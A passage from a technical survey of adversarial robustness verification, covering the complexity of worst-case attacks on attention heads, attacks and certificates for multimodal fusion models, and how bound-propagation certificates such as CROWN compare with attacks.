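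*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* shows that an approximate answer can still be computed in polynomial time when the tokens are binary and the number of heads is small and fixed. The method rounds each head's numerator and denominator and tracks which combinations of these totals the tokens can produce. If each total has 100 rounded levels, there are at most 10^8 combinations for two heads and 10^48 for twelve.

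Maximising each head separately and adding the results gives a certificate for any number of heads. The certificate is exact only if a single input reaches all the maxima.

### Nonlinear layers after the pooling

If a nonlinear layer follows the pooling, the attacker no longer knows in advance which way to push the pooled vector. Lei and colleagues show that this makes the worst-case attack hard to compute even for sum pooling. They use the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target W. Suppose each word contributes either its number or 0, and the margin is the distance between the sum and W. Two ReLUs can compute this distance, as in the network with margin |x − 0.3|. The network then has an adversarial example exactly when some of the numbers add up to W.

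With continuous changes, mean pooling can still make exact verification easier. If each token varies within a box, the possible values of the pooled vector form exactly another box. A complete verifier therefore only has to check the layers after pooling, with the pooled vector as input. For an image with 196 tokens of 64 entries each, this reduces the number of inputs from 12,544 to 64.

Attention pooling produces a more complicated set of pooled vectors. The fixed-query theorem gives the farthest point the pooled vector can reach in any chosen direction, so each direction gives a linear inequality that every pooled vector satisfies. A verifier can pass these inequalities to the next layer as a relaxation, but they may allow vectors that no input produces.

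Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solved the softmax step exactly on very small networks and measured how far the lower bound still fell below the true minimum. With one attention row (the output for a single query), the gap was 0.205, of which 0.157 came from bounding the values separately from the scores. With two rows, the gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from bounding each row separately. In a network with a ReLU layer after the attention, the whole measured gap of 0.625 came from relaxing that layer.

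## Self-attention and fusion layers: when the query can change too

The exact attack on attention pooling requires a fixed query. In self-attention, the adversary changes the queries along with the keys, so each score is a product of two unknowns. The same is true in a fusion layer if the query comes from a second source that the adversary also controls.

Suppose the query is the single number 1 + a and the key is 1 + b, and the adversary chooses a and b between −ρ and ρ. The score is

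(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.

The adversary can maximise a + b by choosing the two numbers separately, but the effect of a on the last term, the product, depends on b. At ρ = 0.1, the product adds at most 0.01 to the score, while a + b adds up to 0.2. At ρ = 1, the product adds at most 1 and a + b adds up to 2. The score is therefore almost linear for small perturbations, and the product matters more as the radius grows. In a real attention head, the score contains a weighted product for every pair of entries from the two tokens.

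Ataei shows that this product, rather than the softmax, makes the worst case hard to compute. When the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within an interval, sorting is enough to find the worst case.

### Two tokens are enough to make the problem hard

Ataei proves that finding the worst case of one attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens. Each token varies in its own box, one of them supplies the query, and the values stay fixed. Like the proof for pixels shared between tokens, this proof uses the maximum cut problem, but it encodes the whole graph in the entries of two tokens instead of needing many tokens.

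In a slightly simplified version, the graph has L links. The first token has an entry x_i between −1 and 1 for each node i. The second token, which supplies the query, has an entry w_ik between −1 and 1 for each link between nodes i and k. The head's weights give the first token the score

s = Σ w_ik (x_i − x_k) / 2L,

where the sum runs over all links. The first token has value 1, and the second has score 0 and value 0. The output is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which rises with s.

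The score is linear in each x_i when the query is fixed, and linear in the query when the x_i are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every entry is −1 or 1. At such a point, a link adds at most 1/L to the score if its two nodes have opposite signs, and nothing if they have the same sign. The highest score is therefore the largest share of links that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two.

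When four nodes form a square, all four links can run between the groups, so the highest score is 1 and the highest output is 0.73. If at most three links could, the highest output would be 0.68. An exact attack on the head would therefore solve the maximum cut problem.

The number of tokens stays at two, but their length grows with the graph. A graph with 100 nodes and 300 links needs tokens with about 400 entries. The problem is hard because a box with that many dimensions has a huge number of corners. The exact method does work with short lists of candidate tokens, even if the query can change.

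### Why an approximate answer is hard too

A second theorem rules out a general approximation. Ataei considers two-token heads like these whose score can move by between 1.12 and 2 in total. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give, for every such head, an upper bound on the output that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. The proof has four steps:

1. Estimate the highest value of the sum in the score with a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces every −1 or 1 by a vector of length 1. The estimate is never too low, and at most 1.785 times too high.
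2. Divide the sum by this estimate instead of by 2L. The highest score now lies between 0.56 and 1, and the lowest is its negative.
3. Suppose an algorithm bounds the output to within 1/200 of its range. The range is at most 0.463, so the error is at most 0.0024. Converting the output back into a score gives the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038.
4. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 17/16, or 1.0625, unless P = NP.

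The theorem is about upper bounds, but the same argument applies to attacks. If the output an attack found were always within 1/200 of the range from the maximum, adding 0.0024 to it would give an upper bound accurate enough for step 3. So no fast attack on these heads can always get even this close to the maximum.

The first step is probably close to the best possible. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved hypothesis about which problems are hard to approximate, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor below a constant between 1.676 and 1.783. It would then be hard to estimate even the largest score two tokens can produce much more accurately than the relaxation does.

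### Ball-shaped sets and trained heads

Both proofs depend on the corners of boxes. If two tokens vary in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is the product of the two radii multiplied by the largest factor by which the score matrix stretches a vector. Standard linear algebra computes that factor quickly. Ataei leaves the complexity open for balls when there are more keys or the values can change.

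The theorems also leave open how hard the problem is for a typical trained head. They show that every fast method fails on some heads, and the heads in the proofs have weights copied from graphs. The experiments on GPT-2 small provide some evidence about trained heads, though they use balls around the normalised tokens instead of boxes.

Large changes in the scores were common. Letting the query change too made the possible range of the log attention weights about 2.4 times wider. Perturbations of roughly 0.4 percent of a token's length were enough for some log weights to vary over an interval of width 1.

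For one prompt and position, Ataei compared the bounds from an attack and a certificate on all 144 heads. At a radius of 1 percent of each token's length, the median difference between the bounds was 8.7 percent of the output's range. Branch and bound with 24 subproblems per head reduced the median difference to 2.0 percent. On the 24 hardest heads at a radius of 0.2 percent, it fell from 3.7 to 0.49 percent.

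The attack's result did not change during the splitting, so all the improvement came from the certificate. A stronger attack, which alternated between the exact method for the keys and a local search for the query, beat the ordinary one by at most about a billionth of the spread of the head's values, so the ordinary attack was probably close to optimal on these heads.

### Attacking one factor at a time can stall

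Optimising one factor at a time is a natural way to attack a product, because each step is easy, but it can miss the maximum. Suppose an attack maximises uv, where u and v both lie between −1 and 2, and starts at u = v = −0.5. With v fixed at −0.5, the best u is −1, which raises the product to 0.5. With u fixed at −1, the best v is also −1, which raises the product to 1. Changing either number alone can no longer raise the product, so the attack stops, although u = v = 2 gives 4. Gradient ascent on both numbers at once reaches the same point, because both partial derivatives stay negative.

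Restarts solve this small problem, because two thirds of random starts have v above 0, and those lead to 4. But if the objective is a sum of 20 such products, a random start leads to the best value in all of them only about three times in 10,000. An attack could still solve those 20 products separately, but it can't do this for an attention score, where the same entries appear in many products.

An attack can stall in this way on the square from the hardness proof. Suppose two neighbouring nodes have x_i = 1 and the other two have x_i = −1. Two of the square's links run between these groups. The other two links have no effect on the score, so an attack that starts from w_ik = 0 leaves their query entries at 0. All four nodes already have their best values for that query, so the attack stops at an output of 0.62, although 0.73 is possible.

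The guarantee for token-by-token attacks with a fixed query therefore doesn't extend to attacks that also change the query, even if each step is exact.

### What each fusion design allows

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of camera-lidar fusion in vehicles by the stage at which it happens. Data-level fusion adds features from one sensor to the other's input, feature-level fusion combines features inside the network, and decision-level fusion combines separate detections. For an exact attack, the operation that joins the sources matters more than the stage.

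The easiest design gives each source its own network and adds up their class scores. The correct class's lead over a given wrong class is then the camera network's lead plus the lidar network's. If each source has its own perturbation budget, the attack can minimise the two leads separately, and if it does so exactly for both, the attack on the whole network is also exact.

The attack must do this for each wrong class before taking the minimum. Suppose the correct class is "car", and the camera's worst-case lead is −0.5 over "truck" and 2 over "bicycle". For the lidar, the figures are 2 and −0.5. The combined lead is never below 1.5 over either class, so the network is robust. Adding the two branches' worst-case margins gives −1, because it combines an attack towards "truck" on the camera with one towards "bicycle" on the lidar.

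If the sources share a budget, the adversary must also decide how to divide it. In the example below, the adversary may make two changes in total, and the table shows how far changes to each source can lower the correct class's lead over one wrong class.

| Changes to the source | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A greedy attack makes its first change to the lidar and then its second to the lidar as well, which lowers the lead by 0.8 in total, whereas making both changes to the camera lowers it by 1.5. Trying every way to divide the budget among the sources is quick when the budget is a small whole number. For many sources or a Euclidean limit, the dynamic programming used for budgets shared across tokens also works.

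Many networks instead concatenate the features and pass them to further layers. A linear layer keeps the sum structure, but a ReLU network does not. For example, let u and v be a camera and a lidar feature, each between 0 and 1 and both 0 on the clean input, and let the margin be 1 − 2 relu(u + v − 1). Changing either feature alone leaves the margin at 1, but setting both to 1 lowers it to −1. An attack on one source at a time therefore finds no adversarial example, and the gradient at the clean input is zero. An exact attack has to use a general method such as branch and bound, with the features of both sources as its input.

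Gating uses one source to scale the features of another, for example to reduce the camera's influence at night. If the gate and the feature are single numbers with independent ranges, their lowest product is at one of the four combinations of endpoints. With many gates, the lead is a sum of products. If the gates and features are linear in their inputs, this sum has the same form as the score in the two-token proof, so finding its minimum over boxes is NP-hard.

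Ataei doesn't analyse fusion layers, but the theorems have consequences for them. Suppose that in cross-attention, text supplies the queries and an image supplies the keys and values. If only the image tokens change, and they vary independently, the fixed-query method finds the exact worst case of a single head. If the text can change too, the two-token proof also applies, with one image token varying and a fixed one serving as the token with score 0 and value 0.

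Finding the worst case is still hard when only the text can change and there are many image tokens, because the maximum cut proof for shared pixels applies again. The query has one entry for each node, and fixed keys produce the scores x_i − x_k and x_k − x_i for every link between nodes i and k. With two image tokens, the worst case is easy to find because the output depends on the difference between two scores, which is linear in the query.

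Even when only the image changes, the exact method covers changes to the tokens that one cross-attention layer reads. It does not cover changes to pixels, because each pixel normally influences many of those tokens.

### Attacks on a single source

Fusion should help if only one source is attacked, because the others still carry correct information. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) showed that standard training does not guarantee this benefit, even when that source has only noise or corruption.

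Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested deliberate attacks on models with three sources. In their definition, the adversary chooses one source and changes it within a limit, while the others stay clean. A verifier for this threat would check each source in turn and keep the lowest margin. They ran PGD for ten steps on three tasks:

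- recognising actions from video frames, motion and sound
- detecting objects from a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from stereo cameras
- judging sentiment from video, sound and text, where the attack on the text replaced one word per sentence

An attack on any one source could outweigh the two clean ones. A three-source model did not always do better than a one-source model under the same attack.

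As a defence, Yang and colleagues added a small network that estimates which source disagrees with the others. Its output sets the weights of four fusion operations, three of which each leave out one source. Compared with earlier defences, robustness improved by 7.8 to 25.2 percent on action recognition, 19.7 to 48.2 percent on object detection and 1.6 to 6.7 percent on sentiment analysis. The attacker had access to the defence but used ten steps of PGD, which are not guaranteed to find the worst case. The defence also multiplies features by weights that depend on all three sources, which makes an exact attack harder.

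Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar detectors through the camera alone, by adding a printed patch to a target object or to the road. For patches on the object, the table gives the target's average detection score before and after the attack. For patches on the road, it gives the mean average precision (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) before and after the attack.

| Model | How it combines the sensors | Patch on the object | Patch on the road |
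|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | cross-attention | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | cross-attention | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | features aligned in a 3D grid | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | camera features added to lidar points | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | features aligned in a bird's-eye view | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
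| BEVFusion-PKU | features aligned in a bird's-eye view | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |

No design was the most robust to both attacks. The cross-attention models withstood the patch on the road but lost the largest share of their score when the patch was on the object. The two bird's-eye-view models showed the reverse pattern. In a test with photographs of real patches, the average score for pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

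### A certificate for rotated and shifted cars

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies camera-lidar detectors against changes to both sensors at once. The adversary may turn the car ahead by up to 30 degrees, or place it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. A single number, the angle or the distance, determines both the image and the lidar points, so the adversary has only one dimension to search.

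The method certifies a smoothed detector, which adds random noise to both inputs and takes the median of many outputs. For rotation, it divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and draws 1,000 noisy samples for each. The guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence. It also depends on an assumption that, within a small enough step, no intermediate angle changes the inputs more than the end points do. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption by experiment but did not prove it.

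They tested two fusion models, a camera model and a lidar model in 62 simulated scenes for each type of change. The attack tried angles 0.01 degrees apart and distances 0.001 metres apart. Each cell below gives the percentage of scenes in which the smoothed detector withstood the attack, followed by the certified percentage. A car counts as detected if the confidence is above 0.8. It counts as located if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes is more than half the volume they cover together.

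| Model | Rotation, detected | Rotation, located | Shift, detected | Shift, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 80.65 / 75.81 | 3.23 / 0 | 27.42 / 27.42 | 1.61 / 0 |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0 / 0 | 54.84 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80.65 / 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.00 / 50.00 | 98.39 / 53.23 | 83.87 / 61.29 | 80.65 / 48.39 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8.06 / 0 |

For detection under rotation, the attack and certificate percentages are equal for each fusion model, so they determine the true rate, subject to the stated confidence and assumption. For location, the bounds can be far apart. CLOCs located the car in 98.39 percent of the scenes under attack, but the certificate covers only 53.23 percent.

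COMMIT concludes that current fusion models are more robust than models with one sensor. The table supports this for CLOCs, except that the camera model has a higher certified detection rate under rotation. FocalsConv detects every rotated car but never locates one accurately under attack, and the shift attack makes it miss the car in every scene. Robustness therefore also depends on how the network combines the two sensors.

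### A separate budget for each source

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, let the adversary change a limited number of elements in each source, such as pixels, video frames or short pieces of sound, to any value. They point out that separate limits don't form an ordinary norm ball. For example, if the adversary may change eight video frames and eight audio frames, a certificate for any 16 changes would be unnecessarily weak, because it would also have to cover 16 changed video frames.

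One of MMCert's tests uses a network that recognises emotions by fusing 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames through attention. MMCert repeatedly keeps 5 random video frames and 1,000 random audio frames, classifies each sample, and takes a vote over the results. The method needs no analysis of the attention layer, because the guarantee depends only on how often a random sample avoids the changed frames.

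With eight changes in each source, a sample has a 61 percent chance of avoiding all of them. The attack can influence only the other 39 percent of samples, and at worst it moves them all from the winning class to the runner-up. The vote is therefore safe if the winner leads by at least 78 percent of all samples. The method can't try every possible sample, so it estimates the lead from 100 of them, which makes the guarantee probabilistic, with 99.9 percent confidence for each input.

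MMCert certified more than 40 percent of the test inputs at eight changes per source. Randomized ablation, an earlier method for a single source, certified none, but its settings alone explain that result. It pooled all the frames and kept 3,000 of them, so a sample avoided all 16 changes with probability 0.54, and the winning class needed a lead of 0.92 to be certified. Even 100 unanimous votes establish a lead of only 0.87 at this confidence.

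The same calculation explains why MMCert certified nothing at ten changes per source. The required lead there is 0.93, which 100 samples can't establish even if every vote agrees. A thousand unanimous votes would establish a lead of 0.99. The certified accuracy of zero therefore reflects the number of samples and doesn't show that any attack succeeds, though Wang and colleagues attribute it to the attack.

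They also certified a network that finds the road using a colour image and a depth image. Like COMMIT, the method does not have to find the worst input, and its guarantee applies to the smoothed model (here, the vote) rather than to a single run of the original network.

### Vision-language models in 2026

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) gives a deterministic certificate for models that classify an image by comparing its embedding, the vector that an encoder produces, with the embeddings of text labels. Two text prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the embedding space. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane and leaves the rest unchanged.

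At angle φ, every class score has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C are known numbers. Two different score functions are equal at at most two angles in a full turn, and a formula gives those angles. The method can therefore list every change in the prediction along the rotation. In one example, the prediction was "gyoza" for the first 77 percent of the range and then became "samosa".

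This search is exact and complete, but its perturbation set is a curve of embeddings. The set does not cover changes to the pixels or to the text labels, and a point on the curve need not correspond to any real image.

The largest recent study of changes to the image, *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used attacks to test 18 openly available vision-language models on 1,500 questions about images. The text input stayed fixed, while the adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255 or insert misleading text into the image. One standard attack targeted the vision encoder's output, and another lowered the probability of the whole correct answer. A new attack, MANTIS, focused on the first token where the correct answer differs from a chosen wrong one.

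The percentages below are averages over each group, as shares of the questions that the models answered correctly without an attack.

| How the models fuse image and text | Broken by MANTIS but by neither standard pixel attack | Broken by at least one attack of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Through a small connecting module (4 models) | 15.2% | 97.0% |
| Shallow fusion after joint training (7 models) | 17.6% | 88.4% |
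| Deep or early fusion (7 models) | 24.6% | 75.6% |

Models with deep or early fusion withstood more of the attacks overall, but they were also the models in which the standard pixel attacks missed the most errors. The groups of models also differ in age, size and training data, so fusion may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues state that the failure rates are lower bounds.

Changing the text as well as the image enlarges the search space further. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares perturbations of the image, the text, and both together. It uses a heuristic search because the joint space quickly becomes too large to test exhaustively.

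According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have begun to extend randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic guarantees, to the encoders of vision-language models. Certifying a whole model, including its fusion layers and the text it generates, "remains challenging". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that a certificate for models that control robots would have to cover whole sequences of actions, because small errors at each step add up.

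## How certificates are computed and how far they lie from attacks

Most certificates for attention layers and larger image classifiers come from bounding a network one operation at a time. This takes far less computation than an exact search, but the bound can be far below the true worst case.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives every quantity in the network a range that certainly contains it. The input ranges come from the perturbation set. A weighted sum is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range lowers the sum, and highest when each input is at the opposite end. ReLU and the exponential never decrease, so applying them to both ends of a range gives the new range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

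The bound of −0.1 for the running example with c = 1 was too low because it was an interval bound, and intervals don't record that two quantities depend on the same input. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. The results are x and y again, but their intervals have doubled in width, from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2]. Ten such pairs of layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

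### Linear bounds: CROWN

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of this dependence by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of constants. For a ReLU network, it works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin over one wrong class as a weighted sum of the last hidden units.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by a straight line. If its weight is negative, use a line above the ReLU, and if its weight is positive, use a line below it.
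3. Substitute the layer underneath, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's units.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input remains.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the perturbation set with the formula for linear classifiers.

If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The bounds l and u for each unit in a deeper layer come from first running the same procedure on that unit.

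In the running example, both units have negative weights, so CROWN needs only the upper lines, (x + 1)/2 for relu(x) and (1 − x)/4 for relu(−x − 0.5). The margin is therefore at least

1 − 0.3(x + 1) − 0.25c(1 − x).

For c = 1 this equals 0.45 − 0.05x, which has its minimum of 0.4 at x = 1. The bound is exact and proves robustness, which the interval bound couldn't do.

The choice of α matters when weights are positive. The earlier margin 0.2 + |x| − 0.3 relu(x + 0.5) contains |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). With slopes α and β for the lower lines of these two units, the bound is −0.025 + (α − β − 0.225)x. Setting both slopes to 0 gives a minimum of −0.25, while α = 0.225 and β = 0 give −0.025, the same as the linear program. α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient steps. No choice of slopes reaches the true minimum of 0.05 without a split.

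### Linear bounds for self-attention

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this approach to self-attention, where queries, keys and values all vary. The main new ingredient is a pair of planes for a product xy. If x is at least l_x and y lies between l_y and u_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) and (x − l_x)(u_y − y) are both at least zero. Multiplying out gives

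l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y.

The method uses these planes to bound each product of a query entry and a key entry, then adds these bounds to bound the scores. It then bounds each exponential with two lines, sums the results, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and uses the product planes again to bound the attention weights. Finally, it multiplies the weights by the values.

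Every output position of a self-attention layer depends on every input position, so working backwards through it requires coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore work forwards through attention layers, expressing everything in terms of the few perturbed words, and backwards through the other layers. On a small model for Yelp reviews, their method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. A fully backward method certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and a forward method certified only 0.599 in 12 seconds.

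The main experiments used sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, whose layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. The adversary could move one word's vector by a limited Euclidean distance. For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table gives average distances over ten sentences. SST is a collection of film reviews.

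| Data and number of layers | Nearest word that changes the prediction | Certified by linear bounds | Certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Yelp, 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SST, 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST, 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SST, 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each extra layer makes the interval certificate about a thousand times smaller. The linear certificate also shrinks with depth, while the distance to the nearest harmful word barely changes. This suggests that the linear certificate is getting looser but does not prove it. The certificate covers every vector within its radius, most of which correspond to no word, and a harmful vector may lie much closer than the nearest harmful word.

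### Two planes for every product

The product xy has a second upper plane, l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y, where u_x is the highest value of x. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the two upper planes are simply x and y. Which one is better depends on what the network computes next. To bound xy − x, the plane x gives the exact maximum of 0, while the plane y gives 1. To bound xy − (x + y)/2, either plane alone gives 0.5, but their average gives the exact maximum of 0.

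Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, turn this choice into one of ReLU slope, which existing methods can make. The lower of two planes P and Q equals P − relu(P − Q). Replacing the ReLU by its lower line with slope α gives (1 − α)P + αQ, a mixture of the two planes. One version of their tool picks P or Q by a fixed rule, and the other optimises every α by gradient descent.

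They compared both versions with the method of Shi and colleagues on ten models, with 140 verification tasks per model. On one-layer models, the certified radii were similar. On six-layer models, the rule gave radii up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's, and the optimisation gave radii up to 3.6 times as large. The rule did worse than the older method in a few cases, and the optimisation did worse in one. These comparisons show that the older certificates were loose, but they don't measure how loose the new ones still are.

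### Two parts of the gap

If an attack finds an input x̂ and a certificate gives the bound L, the gap between them has two parts:

m(x̂) − L = [m(x̂) − m*] + [m* − L].

The first part is the attack's distance from the true worst case, and the second is the certificate's. Two versions of the running example show that the same gap can come entirely from either part. In both, PGD starts from a positive x.

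| Network | Attack | Certificate | True worst case | Attack's part | Certificate's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 (intervals) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c = 2.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 (linear bounds) | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the values 0.4 and −0.1 can't tell the first network, which is robust but has a loose proof, from the second, which is fragile but was tested with a weak attack.

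If we know a network's exact robust accuracy, we can work out how much of the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is due to the attack and how much to the certificate. On the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues solved at radius 0.3, the certificate accounted for three quarters of the gap.

Even when the exact value is unknown, a better certificate or attack gives a minimum for the error in the earlier bound. If a new certificate raises the lower bound from L to L′, the old one was too low by at least L′ − L.

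### Better softmax bounds on small image transformers

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's verifier, Vertex-CROWN, uses CROWN to find a range for every attention score and then solves the softmax step exactly by sorting. They tested it on small MNIST classifiers that split each image into 16 or 49 patches, one per token. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified, averaged over two or three training seeds.

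| Task and number of tokens | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

For two digits at radius 0.03 with 16 tokens, the average certified margin rose from −8.3 to 2.4, so CROWN's bound was too low by at least 10.7 on average. For ten digits at the same radius, the margin rose from −30.8 to −7.4, so CROWN's bound was even looser, too low by at least 23.4 on average. The certification rate for ten digits was 1.2 percent, which could mean that the network is fragile or that the new bound is still too loose.

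Tests on synthetic attention problems paired each certificate with the best attack found. With 128 tokens, Vertex-CROWN certified none of 600 trials, and its average margin bound was −0.53. The best attacks left an average margin of only 0.01. Even an exact bound could not have averaged more than that, so the looseness of the relaxation only partly explains the failure to certify.

Adding a ReLU network after the attention reduces the benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a combination of CROWN and Vertex-CROWN certified 14.0 percent of images at radius 0.02, compared with 5.6 percent for CROWN alone. These rates count misclassified images as failures.

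### First-order and second-order accuracy

Ataei compared certificates for GPT-2's attention heads with the exact worst cases given by the fixed-query method. The attack had already reached those worst cases, so the gap between the attack and the certificates came entirely from looseness in the certificates.

When the perturbation radius ρ is small, a head's output can move over a range roughly proportional to ρ. A certificate is accurate to first order if its gap shrinks at least in proportion to ρ, and to second order if it shrinks at least in proportion to ρ². If the gap is proportional to ρ, the bound overestimates by about the same share of the output's range at every small radius, whereas if the gap is proportional to ρ², halving the radius halves that share.

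Ataei constructs one certificate of each kind. The first-order certificate finds the worst attention weights that the score ranges allow and gives every token its worst value. It can be loose because it may combine a weight and a value that no single input produces together, as in the earlier example where a token's score rose as its value fell.

The second-order certificate adds variables for the products of attention weights and token changes. It collects them in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, which stops the weights and values from varying independently. The actual products always satisfy this condition. The certificate uses the exponential itself as the lower bound and a straight line as the upper bound. The line's error shrinks with the square of the score range, which makes the certificate accurate to second order.

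The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the range over which the output can move, for 144 heads and five prompts. The radius is a percentage of each token's length.

| Radius | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | First-order certificate | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 570 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 740 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,120 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
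| 2 | 1,680 | 25.5 | 19.9 | 21.5 | 4.8 |

CROWN also behaved like a second-order method here, although nobody has proved that it is one. Its gap was more than four times as large as the second-order certificate's, but it took about 0.02 seconds per case, compared with a median of 10 seconds for the second-order certificate.

When the query can change too, no exact value is available, so Ataei measured the gap between each certificate's bound and the best attack. At a radius of 1 percent, this gap was 9.8 percent of the head's output range for the second-order certificate and 217 percent for CROWN.

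### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Suppose a method computes an upper bound on x² + y² over the disc of radius 1, where the true maximum is 1, by bounding each square separately with a straight line. A line that lies above x² between −1 and 1 has a height of at least 1 at both ends, so its height at x = 0, which is the average of the two, is also at least 1. The same is true for y², so adding the two lines gives a bound of at least 2. The bound is too high because the method adds the maxima of x² and y², which occur at different points of the disc.

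Bounding d squares separately overestimates their sum by a factor of d. Layer normalisation computes a variance, which is a sum of squares. For GPT-2's tokens of 768 entries, Ataei shows that bounding the squares separately overestimates the variance's second-order term by a factor of 767. Better slopes can't remove this error, because every line that bounds a square from above overestimates it at the centre. In the tests on GPT-2 heads, up to 500 rounds of slope optimisation in α-CROWN changed the ratio of its gap to the second-order certificate's gap by less than 0.1 percent.

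Ataei also tested the explanation on whole GPT-2 blocks, which contain attention, layer normalisation and a small feed-forward network. The test bounded the nonlinear part of a block's effect on a head in the next block. Over 132 cases, the theory predicted that bounding each operation separately would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times higher than predicted. CROWN was generally loosest where the theory predicted the largest overestimates, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Much of the looseness in deep transformers may therefore come from how certificates combine operations, and a tighter bound for softmax alone won't remove it.

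### Bracketing a certified radius

A certified radius gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and an attack gives an upper bound. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, use such brackets for networks where they disabled some units to remove one skill and keep another. Their radius measures how far a region of inputs can grow before the claim about a skill fails. For small ReLU networks, bisection with an exact solver finds this radius to within a tolerance. If the solver times out, the procedure treats the tested radius as unproved. The lower end of the bracket stays valid, but the claim may still hold at the upper end.

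An exact solver can't encode a transformer with softmax and layer normalisation, so Uddin and colleagues certify a radius by bound propagation and use an attack to search for failures beyond it. This method handled about nine times as many perturbed dimensions as exact solving. On problems small enough for both methods, the certified radii were equal, but this agreement may not hold on larger problems because linear bounds loosen as networks grow.

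The upper end can also be far off. In one network built for the purpose, the skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 points of a test grid and at 300 random inputs, but the solver found it intact in a strip 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points.

### Training networks to be easy to certify

In the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.39 percent when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. SortNet, an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, achieves this, while the best ReLU network reaches 35.84 percent. Accuracy under attack is much higher, with large adversarially trained networks already above 70 percent on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2023. These results come from different networks, so the difference of about 30 points is not the gap between attacked and certified accuracy for any one network.

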